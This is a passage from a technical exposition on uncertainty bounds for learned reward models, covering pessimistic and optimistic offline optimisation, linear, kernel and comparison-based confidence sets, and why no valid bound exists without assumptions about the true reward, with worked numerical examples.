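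The step from π to p_off also requires π to stay within the support of the data, and a finite C_π does not ensure this, because the maximum runs only over inputs that p_off can produce. Suppose the data contain designs a and b equally often, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, while π produces a half of the time and an unseen design c, with an uncertainty of 1, the other half. By the definition C_π is 1, and the formula gives 0.1. The original bound is 2E_π[ĝ] = 1.05. (The last line of the printed proof has p_pre where the theorem has p_off, and the support condition has to change with it.)

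Taken literally, the support condition would rule out the most interesting comparators, which are designs better than any in the data. A reward model with the right structure can relax it. If the true reward is linear in a feature vector φ(x), ratings of some designs carry information about others that share their features. Uehara and colleagues then replace C_π with

C̄_π = max over directions κ of (κᵀE_π[φφᵀ]κ) / (κᵀE_off[φφᵀ]κ).

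Each ratio compares how strongly the comparator and the data vary along one direction of feature space. For example, with two mutations, φ could be (1, 0) for a protein with only the first, (0, 1) for one with only the second, and (1, 1) for one with both. Suppose the data contain the two single mutants equally often and never the double mutant. A comparator that always produces the double mutant is outside the data's support, but C̄_π is only 4 because the single mutants together cover both directions. If the mutations contribute 0.4 and 0.5, the double mutant is worth 0.9, and the guarantee covers it even though no rated design exceeds 0.5. If the data contained only one of the single mutants, C̄_π would be infinite.

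For a well-specified model, the shortfall is then at most √C̄_π times a term that shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of ratings. The extrapolation depends entirely on the linear form. If the two mutations interfere, the double mutant may be worthless, and single-mutant ratings would not show this.

### Optimism when new ratings are available

SEIKO, which collects new ratings as it trains, adds ĝ to the score instead of subtracting it. In round i it obtains ratings for designs drawn from the current model, refits r̂_i and ĝ_i to all the ratings so far, and chooses the next model p_i to maximise

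E_p[r̂_i + ĝ_i] − α·KL(p‖p_pre) − α(i − 1)·KL(p‖p_{i−1}).

The KL penalty relative to the previous model p_{i−1} grows with every round, so the model changes less each time. Substituting each round's solution into the next gives p_i(x) proportional to p_pre(x)·exp(m_i(x)/α), where m_i is the average of the optimistic rewards r̂ + ĝ from rounds 1 to i.

For the optimistic reward, the two halves of the assumption exchange places in the proof. The limit on underestimates gives E_π[r − r̂ − ĝ] ≤ 0 at the comparator. The limit on overestimates gives E_p[r̂ + ĝ − r] ≤ 2E_p[ĝ] at the optimiser's own outputs. Over K rounds, Uehara and colleagues obtain

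J(π) − (1/K)·Σ J(p_i) ≤ (2/K)·Σ E_{p_i}[ĝ_i]

with probability at least 1 − Kδ. The comparator's uncertainty has disappeared, so π may produce designs that nobody has rated. SEIKO pays for uncertainty where it goes itself, and because it collects its next ratings there, the payment reduces later uncertainty.

Among the three candidates, A has the highest optimistic reward, at 1.55 against 0.8 for B and 0.65 for C, so an optimistic optimiser picks A and loses 0.35 in true reward. Suppose the new ratings of A lower its score to 0.32 and its uncertainty to 0.1. Its optimistic reward falls to 0.42, and the optimiser would now pick B. With a fixed dataset, there would be no new ratings to correct the estimate, and the optimiser would keep picking A.

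If the reward is linear in d features, the average shortfall over K rounds shrinks roughly as d/√K. This average includes the early rounds, in which SEIKO tries poor designs, and the guarantee gives no separate bound for the last model. It suits a laboratory in which a failed design wastes one assay better than a deployed system in which a bad output does harm.

### Sequences of decisions

Jin and colleagues extend the pessimistic bound to an agent that acts for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h it proceeds as follows:

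1. For every state s and action a, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of what follows.
2. Subtract the uncertainty quantifier Γ_h(s, a), which bounds the error of that estimate.
3. Clip the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the agent can still earn.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and pass its value back to step h − 1.

If Γ is a valid ξ-uncertainty quantifier, the learned policy's shortfall against the optimal policy π* is, with probability at least 1 − ξ, at most

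2·Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where s_h and a_h are the states and actions that π* would encounter in the true environment. For H = 1 this is the basic bound without a KL penalty. If every step along the optimal path has an uncertainty of 0.02 and H is 20, the guaranteed shortfall is at most 0.8 out of a possible total of 20.

The proof again separates errors along the learned policy's path, where the spurious correlation described earlier arises, from errors along the optimal path, which Jin and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty. Subtracting a valid Γ ensures that spurious correlation contributes at most zero, which leaves only the intrinsic uncertainty. With finitely many states and deterministic transitions, that uncertainty depends only on how often the data contain the steps of the optimal path. Coverage of other paths does not affect the bound, and the algorithm does not need to know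 which path is optimal.

No other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Jin and colleagues define an unscaled uncertainty that depends only on the features in the data. Their Γ multiplies this uncertainty by a factor that grows with d and H. They prove that every algorithm has some environment and dataset on which the expected ratio of its shortfall to the unscaled uncertainty along the optimal path is at least a fixed positive constant. Another algorithm might reduce the factor, but it cannot remove the dependence on how well the data cover the optimal path.

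### When pessimism beats the naive method

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, start from a more general problem. A decision-maker wants to maximise f but maximises a proxy f̂ instead. Let x* be the best choice under f. The loss from using the proxy is at most

min over x of ([f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]) + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)].

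The minimum is small if there is at least one good choice that the proxy does not badly underestimate, but the maximum is small only if the proxy does not badly overestimate any choice. For the greedy optimiser in the three-candidate example, the minimum is −0.25 and the largest overestimate is 0.6. They sum to 0.35, which equals the loss from choosing A.

The authors apply this to policies learned from a fixed dataset. Let μ_π be a high-probability bound on the error in the estimated value of policy π. The naive method takes the estimates at face value, while the pessimistic one subtracts a penalty with a weight w between 0 and 1. The loss is then at most

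min over π of ([shortfall of π] + (1 + w)μ_π) + (1 − w)·(max over π of μ_π),

with w = 0 for the naive method. Full pessimism, w = 1, removes the maximum and leaves twice the comparator's uncertainty, as in the basic bound. If an optimal policy has an uncertainty of 0.05 and the most uncertain policy has 1, the guarantee improves from 1.05 to 0.1. If every policy has an uncertainty of 0.05, both methods have the same guarantee of 0.1. Pessimism thus helps most when the data say much about some good policy and little about many others.

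An example from Buckman and colleagues has 1,000 actions with rewards of 0 or 1. The first action yields a reward of 1 in 99 per cent of trials on average and has 10,000 trials in the data. Each of the others yields a reward of 1 with probability 1 per cent and has a single trial. The probability that at least one of those single trials succeeds, giving its action a perfect record, is 0.99996. The first action almost certainly has at least one failure among its 10,000 trials, so the naive method nearly always chooses an action with an expected reward of 0.01. A standard confidence bound that holds for all 1,000 actions at once with probability 95 per cent allows an error of about 0.02 for the first action and more than 1 for the others. The pessimistic method therefore chooses the first action.

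Comparing upper bounds does not prove that the naive method does worse on a given problem, because its bound may be loose. Buckman and colleagues argue that the bound will usually be nearly tight, because good policies are rare and most policies are poorly covered. The naive method will therefore probably overestimate some poorly covered policies and select a bad one. They also write that the best pessimism weight w generally lies between the extremes. This must refer to actual performance, since the bound never gets worse as w rises.

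Their experiments partly support this argument. In a small grid world, the results matched the theory's qualitative predictions. The naive method needs varied data and does poorly on data from a nearly deterministic policy, whereas the uncertainty-based method needs only data on the states a near-optimal policy visits. In four simplified Atari games, neural networks trained naively did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal player. The pessimistic networks imitated the near-optimal player and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied. In one game, Freeway, they barely improved on imitation, even at intermediate levels of exploration where the naive method was close to optimal.

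The Atari result is only indirect evidence for uncertainty oracles. The authors knew of no usable uncertainty estimate for neural networks in 2020, so they penalised deviation from the policy that had collected the data. They show that this kind of penalty amounts to assuming maximum uncertainty about every departure from that policy. The penalty does not shrink as data accumulate, and the method may never reach the optimal policy even with infinite data.

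### What the guarantee leaves open

All these pessimistic bounds are relative to a comparator. If the ratings cover only mediocre designs, and everything else has high uncertainty, the comparators with small 2E_π[ĝ] are mediocre too. The bound can then hold even if the optimiser finds nothing better than a mediocre design.

Pessimistic optimisation can even lower the true reward below that of the pretrained model. Suppose 90 per cent of the pretrained model's designs are of a type that nobody has rated, with a true reward and score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.8. The other 10 per cent have a true reward and score of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Subtracting the uncertainty from the score gives pessimistic rewards of 0 and 0.25, so under a weak KL penalty the optimiser moves almost entirely to the worse designs. The expected true reward falls from 0.75 to about 0.3. The oracle is still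 valid, and the loss is within the bound against the pretrained model, 2E_pre[ĝ] = 1.45. A stronger KL penalty would limit the loss by keeping the policy near its starting point.

The guarantee is empty when ĝ is large everywhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ĝ is at least 0.5 at every input, the bound on the shortfall, 2E_π[ĝ], is at least 1 for every comparator π, and the shortfall can never exceed 1. If ĝ is also constant, like the constant oracle, it has no effect on the choice of policy. To improve that choice, ĝ must be lower on at least some good outputs than on outputs the reward model overrates.

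## Building a valid bound when the reward model is well specified

An uncertainty oracle can be low at an unrated input only if ratings of other inputs limit the possible rewards there. This requires an assumption about the form of r. A reward model is well specified if its function class contains the true reward, which is the realisability assumption. For several function classes, theorems give an explicit formula for the oracle under this assumption. The formula for linear rewards is the simplest, and most of the others have a similar form.

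### The linear bound

Suppose every input has a known vector φ(x) of d features, and the true reward is r(x) = θ*ᵀφ(x) for some unknown coefficient vector θ*. From n ratings yᵢ = r(xᵢ) + εᵢ, form the matrices

Σ = φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ and V = Σ + λI,

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0. Σ records how much data there are in each direction of feature space. Ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty of λ‖θ‖², gives the estimate

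θ̂ = V⁻¹(y₁φ(x₁) + … + yₙφ(xₙ)),

and the reward model is r̂(x) = θ̂ᵀφ(x). Substituting θ*ᵀφ(xᵢ) + εᵢ for each rating splits the error in two:

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹z − λV⁻¹θ*, with z = ε₁φ(x₁) + … + εₙφ(xₙ).

The vector z collects the rating noise, and the other term is the bias from the penalty, which pulls θ̂ towards zero. Multiplying by φ(x) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ √(φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x)) · (√(zᵀV⁻¹z) + √λ‖θ*‖).

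The input x appears only in the first factor, while the noise enters only through zᵀV⁻¹z, which is a single number for the whole dataset. Bounding that number therefore bounds the error at every input simultaneously, wherever the inputs lie, without a union bound over them.

In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, bounded the noise term for noise that is σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1 for simplicity, their argument has three steps:

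1. For any fixed vector u, the quantity exp(uᵀz − ½uᵀΣu) has an expected value of at most 1. It is a product of one factor per rating, and the sub-Gaussian condition keeps the mean of each factor at or below 1.
2. Average this quantity over u drawn from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ. The expected value is still at most 1, and the average works out to λ^(d/2)·det(V)^(−½)·exp(½zᵀV⁻¹z).
3. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Solving for zᵀV⁻¹z gives the bound.

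Restoring σ, and writing S for a known upper bound on ‖θ*‖, the uncertainty oracle is

ĝ(x) = β·√(φ(x)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ(x)),

β = σ√(2 log(det(Σ + λI)^½ λ^(−d/2)/δ)) + √λ·S.

The vectors φ(x) with equal uncertainty form an ellipsoid, long in the directions with many ratings and short in those with few.

### Two features, 104 ratings

Take the protein with two possible mutations again, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the single mutants and (1, 1) is the double mutant. A laboratory has 100 ratings of (1, 0), 4 of (0, 1) and none of (1, 1). Let λ = 1, σ = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05. Then V is diagonal with entries 101 and 5, its determinant is 505, and

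β = 0.1·√(2 log(22.5/0.05)) + 1 ≈ 0.35 + 1 = 1.35.

| Design | Ratings | ĝ with λ = 1 | ĝ with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The double mutant has a finite bound even though it has no ratings, because the linear assumption makes its reward θ₁ + θ₂ and the ratings of the single mutants limit both coefficients. Almost all the uncertainty about (1, 1) comes from the rarer mutation, so the most efficient way to reduce it is to rate more copies of (0, 1). With 100 ratings of each single mutant, ĝ(1, 1) falls to 0.20.

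These bounds are valid but fairly loose. If the true coefficients are 0.4 and 0.5, ridge regression with λ = 1 shrinks the second to 0.4 on average. The typical error at (0, 1) is then about 0.11, less than a fifth of the bound. Most of β is the term √λ·S, which allows for the worst possible shrinkage. Lowering λ to 0.01 cuts β to 0.56 and more than halves every entry in the table.

A smaller λ loosens the bound where there are no data. Suppose none of the rated designs contains a third possible mutation. A design with only that mutation has ĝ = β/√λ, which is 1.35 for λ = 1 and 5.6 for λ = 0.01. Both values are at least S. The ratings give no information about this mutation, so the bound only restates, with some slack, the prior assumption that no coefficient exceeds S.

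### What has to be true, and known

Realisability must hold at every input the bound covers, so a perfect fit to the rated inputs is not enough. Suppose again that the mutations interfere and the double mutant is worthless. Then 10,000 ratings of each single mutant would shrink ĝ(1, 1) to 0.02 while r̂(1, 1) settled at 0.9. The extra data would reduce the stated uncertainty but not the error. A feature missing from φ causes the same kind of problem.

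The bound S on the norm of θ* has to be known before fitting. If S is too small, the formula can fail even when every other assumption holds, and if S is too large, the penalty grows most in the directions with the least data.

The noise scale σ must also be known, but bounded ratings give a safe value. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that zero-mean noise within an interval of length 2R is R-sub-Gaussian, so σ = 0.5 always works for ratings between 0 and 1. In the example, this would raise β to 2.75 and ĝ(0, 1) to 1.23, which exceeds the reward's full range. The noise must also have mean zero. If every annotator overrates long answers, the estimate converges to their shared opinion instead of r, and the formula does not count the difference. Other departures from the noise assumptions are easier to handle. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) constructs ellipsoids for noise that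 is dependent from one rating to the next, as it might be when one tired annotator rates a long run of answers. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) constructs them for noise outside the sub-Gaussian family.

Finally, the features must not depend on the ratings. If φ was chosen using the same ratings, then φ(xᵢ) depends on εᵢ, and the first step of the proof fails. A neural reward model that learns its last-layer features from the preference data violates this condition.

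The theorem makes no assumption about the data distribution, so coverage affects the size of ĝ but not its validity. The inputs also don't have to be independent, so an algorithm may choose each new input after seeing all earlier ratings. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues say several previous papers handled this case incorrectly. Their bound also holds after every rating simultaneously, so for SEIKO, one event of probability 1 − δ would cover all rounds and the guarantee would not weaken as rounds accumulate.

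A large number of features loosens the bound even more. Suppose that φ(x) has 4,096 entries, a common size for language models, and that 100,000 ratings between 0 and 1 are spread evenly over unit-length feature vectors in all directions. With σ = 0.5, λ = 1 and S = 1, the multiplier β is about 59, and every unit-length feature vector has an uncertainty of about 12. Because the ratings lie between 0 and 1, even an uncertainty of 1 is vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about six billion ratings. If the features vary mainly along a few directions, the determinant is smaller, and so is β.

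When the inputs do not depend on the noise, as with a fixed dataset, the error at any one input is a fixed combination of the noise terms, which allows a tighter bound. A union bound over the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses multiplies σ by about 15, compared with 115 in the calculation above. This lowers the uncertainty from 12 to 1.7, which is still vacuous. The linear theorem is therefore most useful with a few dozen well-chosen features, or with far more ratings than features.

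### Kernels and Gaussian processes

Few rewards are linear in a short list of features. Kernel methods allow for infinitely many features by replacing φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) with a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. The functions that a kernel generates form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and each function's RKHS norm takes the place of ‖θ‖. This norm measures smoothness, so a function with a small norm cannot change much between two inputs that are similar under the kernel.

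Gaussian process regression expresses the same calculation in probabilities. It starts from a prior under which the rewards of any set of inputs are jointly normal with covariances k(x, x′), and conditions on the ratings. The posterior mean is the kernel version of the ridge estimate. The posterior standard deviation s(x) is small near the data and returns to its prior value far from them. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, extended the noise inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues to infinitely many features. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, state the resulting theorem, which in the notation used here gives

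ĝ(x) = (S + (σ/√λ)·√(2 log(1/δ) + γₙ))·s(x),

where S now bounds the RKHS norm of r. The quantity γₙ is the maximal information gain, the largest value that log det(I + K/λ) can take for n inputs, and K is the matrix of their similarities. For the linear kernel this is the earlier bound, with the determinant at its largest possible value.

Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that the Gaussian process is only an aid to designing the algorithm. The true reward is one fixed function, which need not have been generated by a random process. For the same reason, s(x) alone is not an uncertainty oracle, because the bound's validity depends on the factor multiplying s(x), which contains S.

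How far such a bound extrapolates depends on the kernel. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−D²/2ℓ²) for inputs at distance D, has a length scale ℓ. Suppose all the ratings are of one design, with enough of them to make its reward practically certain. Then s(x) is about 10 per cent of its prior value at a distance of ℓ/10, 80 per cent at ℓ and 99 per cent at 2ℓ. Beyond that the oracle is at least S, so an optimiser that subtracts it will gain little by moving far from the data. With a linear bound, the optimiser can still gain from a new combination of familiar features.

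The maximum information gain can be large. It grows like a power of log n for the squared exponential kernel, but roughly like n^(d/(2ν+d)) for the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. Here d is the number of input dimensions and ν sets the smoothness, so with 20 dimensions and ν = 2.5 the exponent is 0.8. But anyone with the data can calculate the gain for the observed inputs, and *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) proves bounds that use it instead of the maximum.

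Hu and Simchi-Levi asked whether the bound needs the term √γₙ or whether the term is an artefact of the proofs. When inputs are chosen independently of the noise and the kernel meets some regularity conditions, other bounds already replace it with a term logarithmic in n. For inputs chosen in response to earlier ratings, Hu and Simchi-Levi construct a kernel and a sampling rule for which the error at one point, fixed in advance, is of the order of the full bound with probability at least 6/11. Therefore, no narrower interval of this form can be valid for every kernel and every sampling rule. Whether the squared exponential and Matérn kernels allow narrower intervals remains open. BRAID can use the narrower bounds because its dataset is fixed, but SEIKO cannot use them without further justification.

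### The norm bound nobody has

The RKHS norm is the more serious obstacle. It also arises in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by trial while trying never to test a dangerous setting, and which needs a valid error bound to determine which settings are safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports no practically relevant case in which anyone has derived a concrete upper bound on the norm from realistic prior knowledge. Researchers testing such methods tend to avoid the problem. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), for example, demonstrates its method on a target function constructed to have a norm of 2 and gives the method 3 as the bound.

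Data alone cannot give an upper bound on the true function's norm, because the smoothest function through the observed points has a norm no larger than that of any other function through them, including the true one. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that a finite dataset generally yields only an underestimate, and that the heuristics practitioners use instead invalidate all the safety guarantees. That paper tries to extrapolate the norm from how quickly the fit improves as data accumulate. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates it. Any such proof needs an extra assumption, because adding a narrow spike between the data points can raise a function's norm without changing how well it fits them.

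*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes instead assuming a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the reward can change. This is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm, and an engineer may well know one for a physical machine. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. It is not obvious what either number would mean for the quality of a chatbot's answers.

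The noise assumption has proved easier to change. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound for noise of limited size. The bound holds with certainty, so it has no failure probability δ, but it cannot rely on errors averaging out. If each rating may be off by 0.1, a thousand ratings of one design could all be 0.1 too high, and the bound has to allow for this. It also still requires r to lie in the RKHS.

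### Any class of functions

The same reasoning works for a class with no convenient formula. Let F be the class, which must contain r, and keep every function that agrees with the reward model closely enough on the data:

F_fit = all f in F for which (f(x₁) − r̂(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − r̂(xₙ))² ≤ b².

If b is large enough for F_fit to contain r with probability at least 1 − δ, then

ĝ(x) = the maximum of |f(x) − r̂(x)| over f in F_fit

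is an uncertainty oracle, because r is one of the functions in the maximum. For a linear class with ridge regression, replacing the condition on the data by (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β² gives exactly the elliptical bound.

For a finite class of N functions and inputs that do not depend on the noise, b² = 8σ² log(N/δ) suffices. Since r̂ fits the ratings at least as well as r does, the sum of squared differences between them is at most twice the noise's correlation with r̂ − r. A union bound over the N functions limits this correlation for all of them at once, including r̂. Because the union is over functions instead of inputs, the result again covers every x. For an infinite class, the bound instead uses the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate all the others.

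With N = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, b² is 0.79. For the laboratory's 104 ratings, this means a function in F_fit can differ from r̂ by at most 0.09 at the design with 100 ratings and by at most 0.45 at the design with four. The bound at the double mutant depends on F. If all thousand functions are linear in the two mutations, those in F_fit still differ from r̂ by at most 0.45 there, but if the class allows any interaction between the mutations, their spread can be the whole range of the reward. A richer class therefore makes realisability more plausible but loosens the oracle's bound.

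ĝ(x) is also hard to compute for neural networks, because each x requires a search for the network that fits the data and whose output at x differs most from r̂(x). Gradient descent may miss that network, in which case the estimate is too low and may not bound the reward error.

### Bounds from comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves an elliptical bound for Bradley–Terry data. The reward is linear in features φ(q, a) of a prompt q and a response a. These features can come, for example, from a language model with its final layer removed. The paper keeps them fixed but notes that they could be trained further in OpenAI's InstructGPT. Rewards are in units of the annotators' noise.

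Because comparisons bear only on reward differences, the matrix Σ_D is the average of wwᵀ over the n comparisons, where w is the difference between the features of the two responses. If θ̂ maximises the probability of the recorded choices, then with probability at least 1 − δ

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λS²).

The right-hand side multiplied by √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(φ − v)) bounds, for all responses simultaneously, the error in a response's reward relative to a reference vector v.

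Zhu and colleagues illustrate why the reference vector v matters with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing the responses gives information about the second coefficient but none about the first. At λ = 0.01, the square-root factor for (1, 1) is about 10 without v, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. Subtracting v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the factor drops to about 1. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data as v.

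Two constants limit the practical use of this bound. The theorem does not specify C, so it establishes how the uncertainty scales but supplies no number to subtract from a score. The other constant, κ, is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest reward gap the model allows:

1/κ = 2 + exp(gap) + exp(−gap).

The paper's theorem for pairs uses LS as the gap, where L bounds the length of the feature vectors. Two rewards within ±LS of zero can differ by 2LS, the gap its later theorem uses for rankings split into pairs. 1/κ is about 10 for a gap of 2, 150 for a gap of 5 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. The number of comparisons needed for a given uncertainty grows with 1/κ², so raising the gap from 2 to 10 multiplies that number by about five million.

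This growth is exponential because lopsided comparisons reveal little about the size of the reward gap. If one response is better by 10 units, annotators choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if it is better by 11 units, about once in 60,000. Telling these gaps apart would take a huge number of comparisons. But the theorem treats every comparison as if it were this lopsided, so a dataset full of close calls is much more informative than κ implies. Developers can also partly avoid the problem by comparing responses of similar quality.

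With this confidence set, Zhu and colleagues choose the policy whose average reward is highest under the least favourable θ in the set. This is less cautious than subtracting ĝ from each response's estimated reward, because errors on different responses can cancel. Suppose half of a policy's responses have φ − v = (0, 1) and the other half have (0, −1). Any error in the second coefficient overrates one half by as much as it underrates the other, so the policy's average reward is certain even though the reward of each response is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues also give an example with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n > 1, while their pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

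Annotators often rank several responses at once. The developers of InstructGPT split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and Zhu and colleagues show that a bound of the same form holds for this practice, where n is the number of rankings rather than pairs. Fitting the rankings directly is more efficient in large samples than splitting them into pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) extends the approach to sequences of decisions and uses human choices, without any observed rewards, to construct an uncertainty quantifier of the type that Jin and colleagues defined.

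### Raters who differ

All these results assume that every annotator follows the same Bradley–Terry curve. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability vary. The probability that a rater prefers response i to response j becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(c)·(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where c describes the rater, by age or education for instance, and ρ(c) is the rater's reliability. A value near zero means nearly random choices, and a negative value means that the rater tends to choose the worse response. The reward and the reliability are both linear in known features. Part of ρ must be known beforehand, because the data would otherwise determine only the product of reliability and reward.

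Liu and colleagues fit the two functions by alternating gradient steps and show that, as the number of comparisons grows, the error in r̂(q, a) approaches a normal distribution. The lower end of their confidence interval is

r̂(q, a) − 1.96·√(φ(q, a)ᵀMφ(q, a)/n)

at the 95 per cent level, where M is an estimated covariance matrix that includes the extra uncertainty from not knowing the raters' reliability. They propose a pessimistic best-of-N that picks the response with the highest lower end. The formula has the elliptical shape and no unspecified constant, so one can compute it.

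Its guarantee is weaker because it is asymptotic and pointwise. The theorem doesn't specify how many comparisons are needed before the interval is reliable, and it also requires the gradient steps to start close enough to the true parameters. The interval is guaranteed for each feature vector separately, rather than for all of them at once. For large samples, a multiplier that covers all feature vectors at once is the square root of a chi-squared quantile with d degrees of freedom, which is 2.8 for three features and about 65 for 4,096. Liu and colleagues do use a bound on the whole parameter vector to prove that their best-of-N choice has a shortfall of order 1/√n, but they assert only that a suitable confidence level exists, depending on the number of features and on δ, and don't specify it.

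In simulations with three reward features, their nominal 95 per cent intervals for the parameters contained the true values 95 to 96 per cent of the time with 200 to 600 comparisons. The intervals were wide, with an average width of 1.26 at 600 comparisons for parameters between 0.25 and 0.5. Coverage of the reward was also close to 95 per cent at the four prompt–response pairs they report. These pairs were fixed in advance and the data came from the model that the method fits, so the simulations test the large-sample approximation but not the effects of selection by an optimiser or of misspecification.

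## Why no bound is valid without assumptions about the reward

All the bounds for well-specified reward models assume that the true reward belongs to a given class of functions. A better proof might weaken this assumption but could not remove it, because the same data can be equally consistent with two reward functions that differ on an input nobody has rated.

### Two rewards that produce the same data

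Suppose the rewards r₁ and r₂ give every possible dataset the same probability but differ by Δ at some input x. This happens whenever they agree on all the inputs that p_off can produce. Suppose also that some procedure computes r̂ and ĝ from the dataset, and that ĝ is valid at x whichever of the two rewards is the true one. Then:

1. If r₁ is true, |r̂(x) − r₁(x)| ≤ ĝ(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. If r₂ is true, the same holds with r₂ in place of r₁.
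2. The datasets have the same distribution in both cases. Each inequality therefore fails with probability at most δ under that one distribution, and both hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.
3. When both hold, Δ ≤ |r₁(x) − r̂(x)| + |r̂(x) − r₂(x)| ≤ 2ĝ(x).

So ĝ(x) ≥ Δ/2 with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The argument uses validity only at x, so the limit holds even if the bound only has to be valid pointwise, not uniformly. It also holds for any architecture or training method, because r̂ and ĝ may be any functions of the data.

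Now suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 but are otherwise unrestricted outside the data. Then r₁(x) could be 0 and r₂(x) could be 1, so ĝ(x) must be at least as large as both r̂(x) and 1 − r̂(x). This trivial bound makes the pessimistic reward of every unrated input zero or less, however high r̂(x) is, so a pessimistic optimiser gains nothing by choosing such an input over a rated one.

An estimate can still be valid by luck. For example, a procedure that always returns ĝ = 0.01 is valid if the reward model's error happens to be at most 0.01 everywhere. But someone who cannot rule out either r₁ or r₂ has no reason to trust the procedure.

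The limit also applies to inputs that are merely rare. If p_off produces x once in a million draws, 10,000 ratings miss it 99 per cent of the time, and the probability in the result drops only from 1 − 2δ to about 1 − 2δ − 0.01. Weak evidence about x helps only a little. Cai and Low (2004), in *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, consider an unknown number with two possible values, Δ apart, and one measurement of it with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Any interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α has an average length of at least

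Δ·(1 − α − Φ(Δ/σ − z_α)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.05 this is close to 90 per cent of Δ when the noise is much larger than the gap, 69 per cent when Δ = σ and 31 per cent when Δ = 2σ. It reaches zero at about 3.3σ.

Even where data are plentiful, guarantees without assumptions are limited. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that if intervals for a new rating must have coverage of at least 1 − α at each input, whatever the distribution, and no single input has positive probability, then the intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the interval at any input must contain any given value with probability at least 1 − α. The average rating at an input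 is r itself, and *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that intervals for it cannot shrink to zero length when the number of distinct inputs is effectively far above n², where n is the number of ratings. With 100,000 ratings, n² is ten billion, and there are about 10³⁷ times as many possible ten-token responses.

### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) sorts the assumptions used for extrapolation into three groups. Some fix a parametric form, such as linearity, that holds everywhere. Others extend a general property, such as smoothness or monotonicity, beyond the data. The rest rely on knowledge of the mechanism, such as a law of physics. Many methods make such an assumption implicitly. An ensemble of decision trees, for example, treats the function as constant beyond the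 data. A neural reward model also returns a score for every input, so it extrapolates in some way whether or not its designers chose how.

The strongest guarantee comes from assuming realisability, meaning that the true reward belongs to a known parametric class. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) points out that a correctly specified model fitted to the training distribution also converges to the right function for the test distribution, with no correction for the shift. But as with the interfering mutations, the parametric form must also be correct at inputs nobody has rated.

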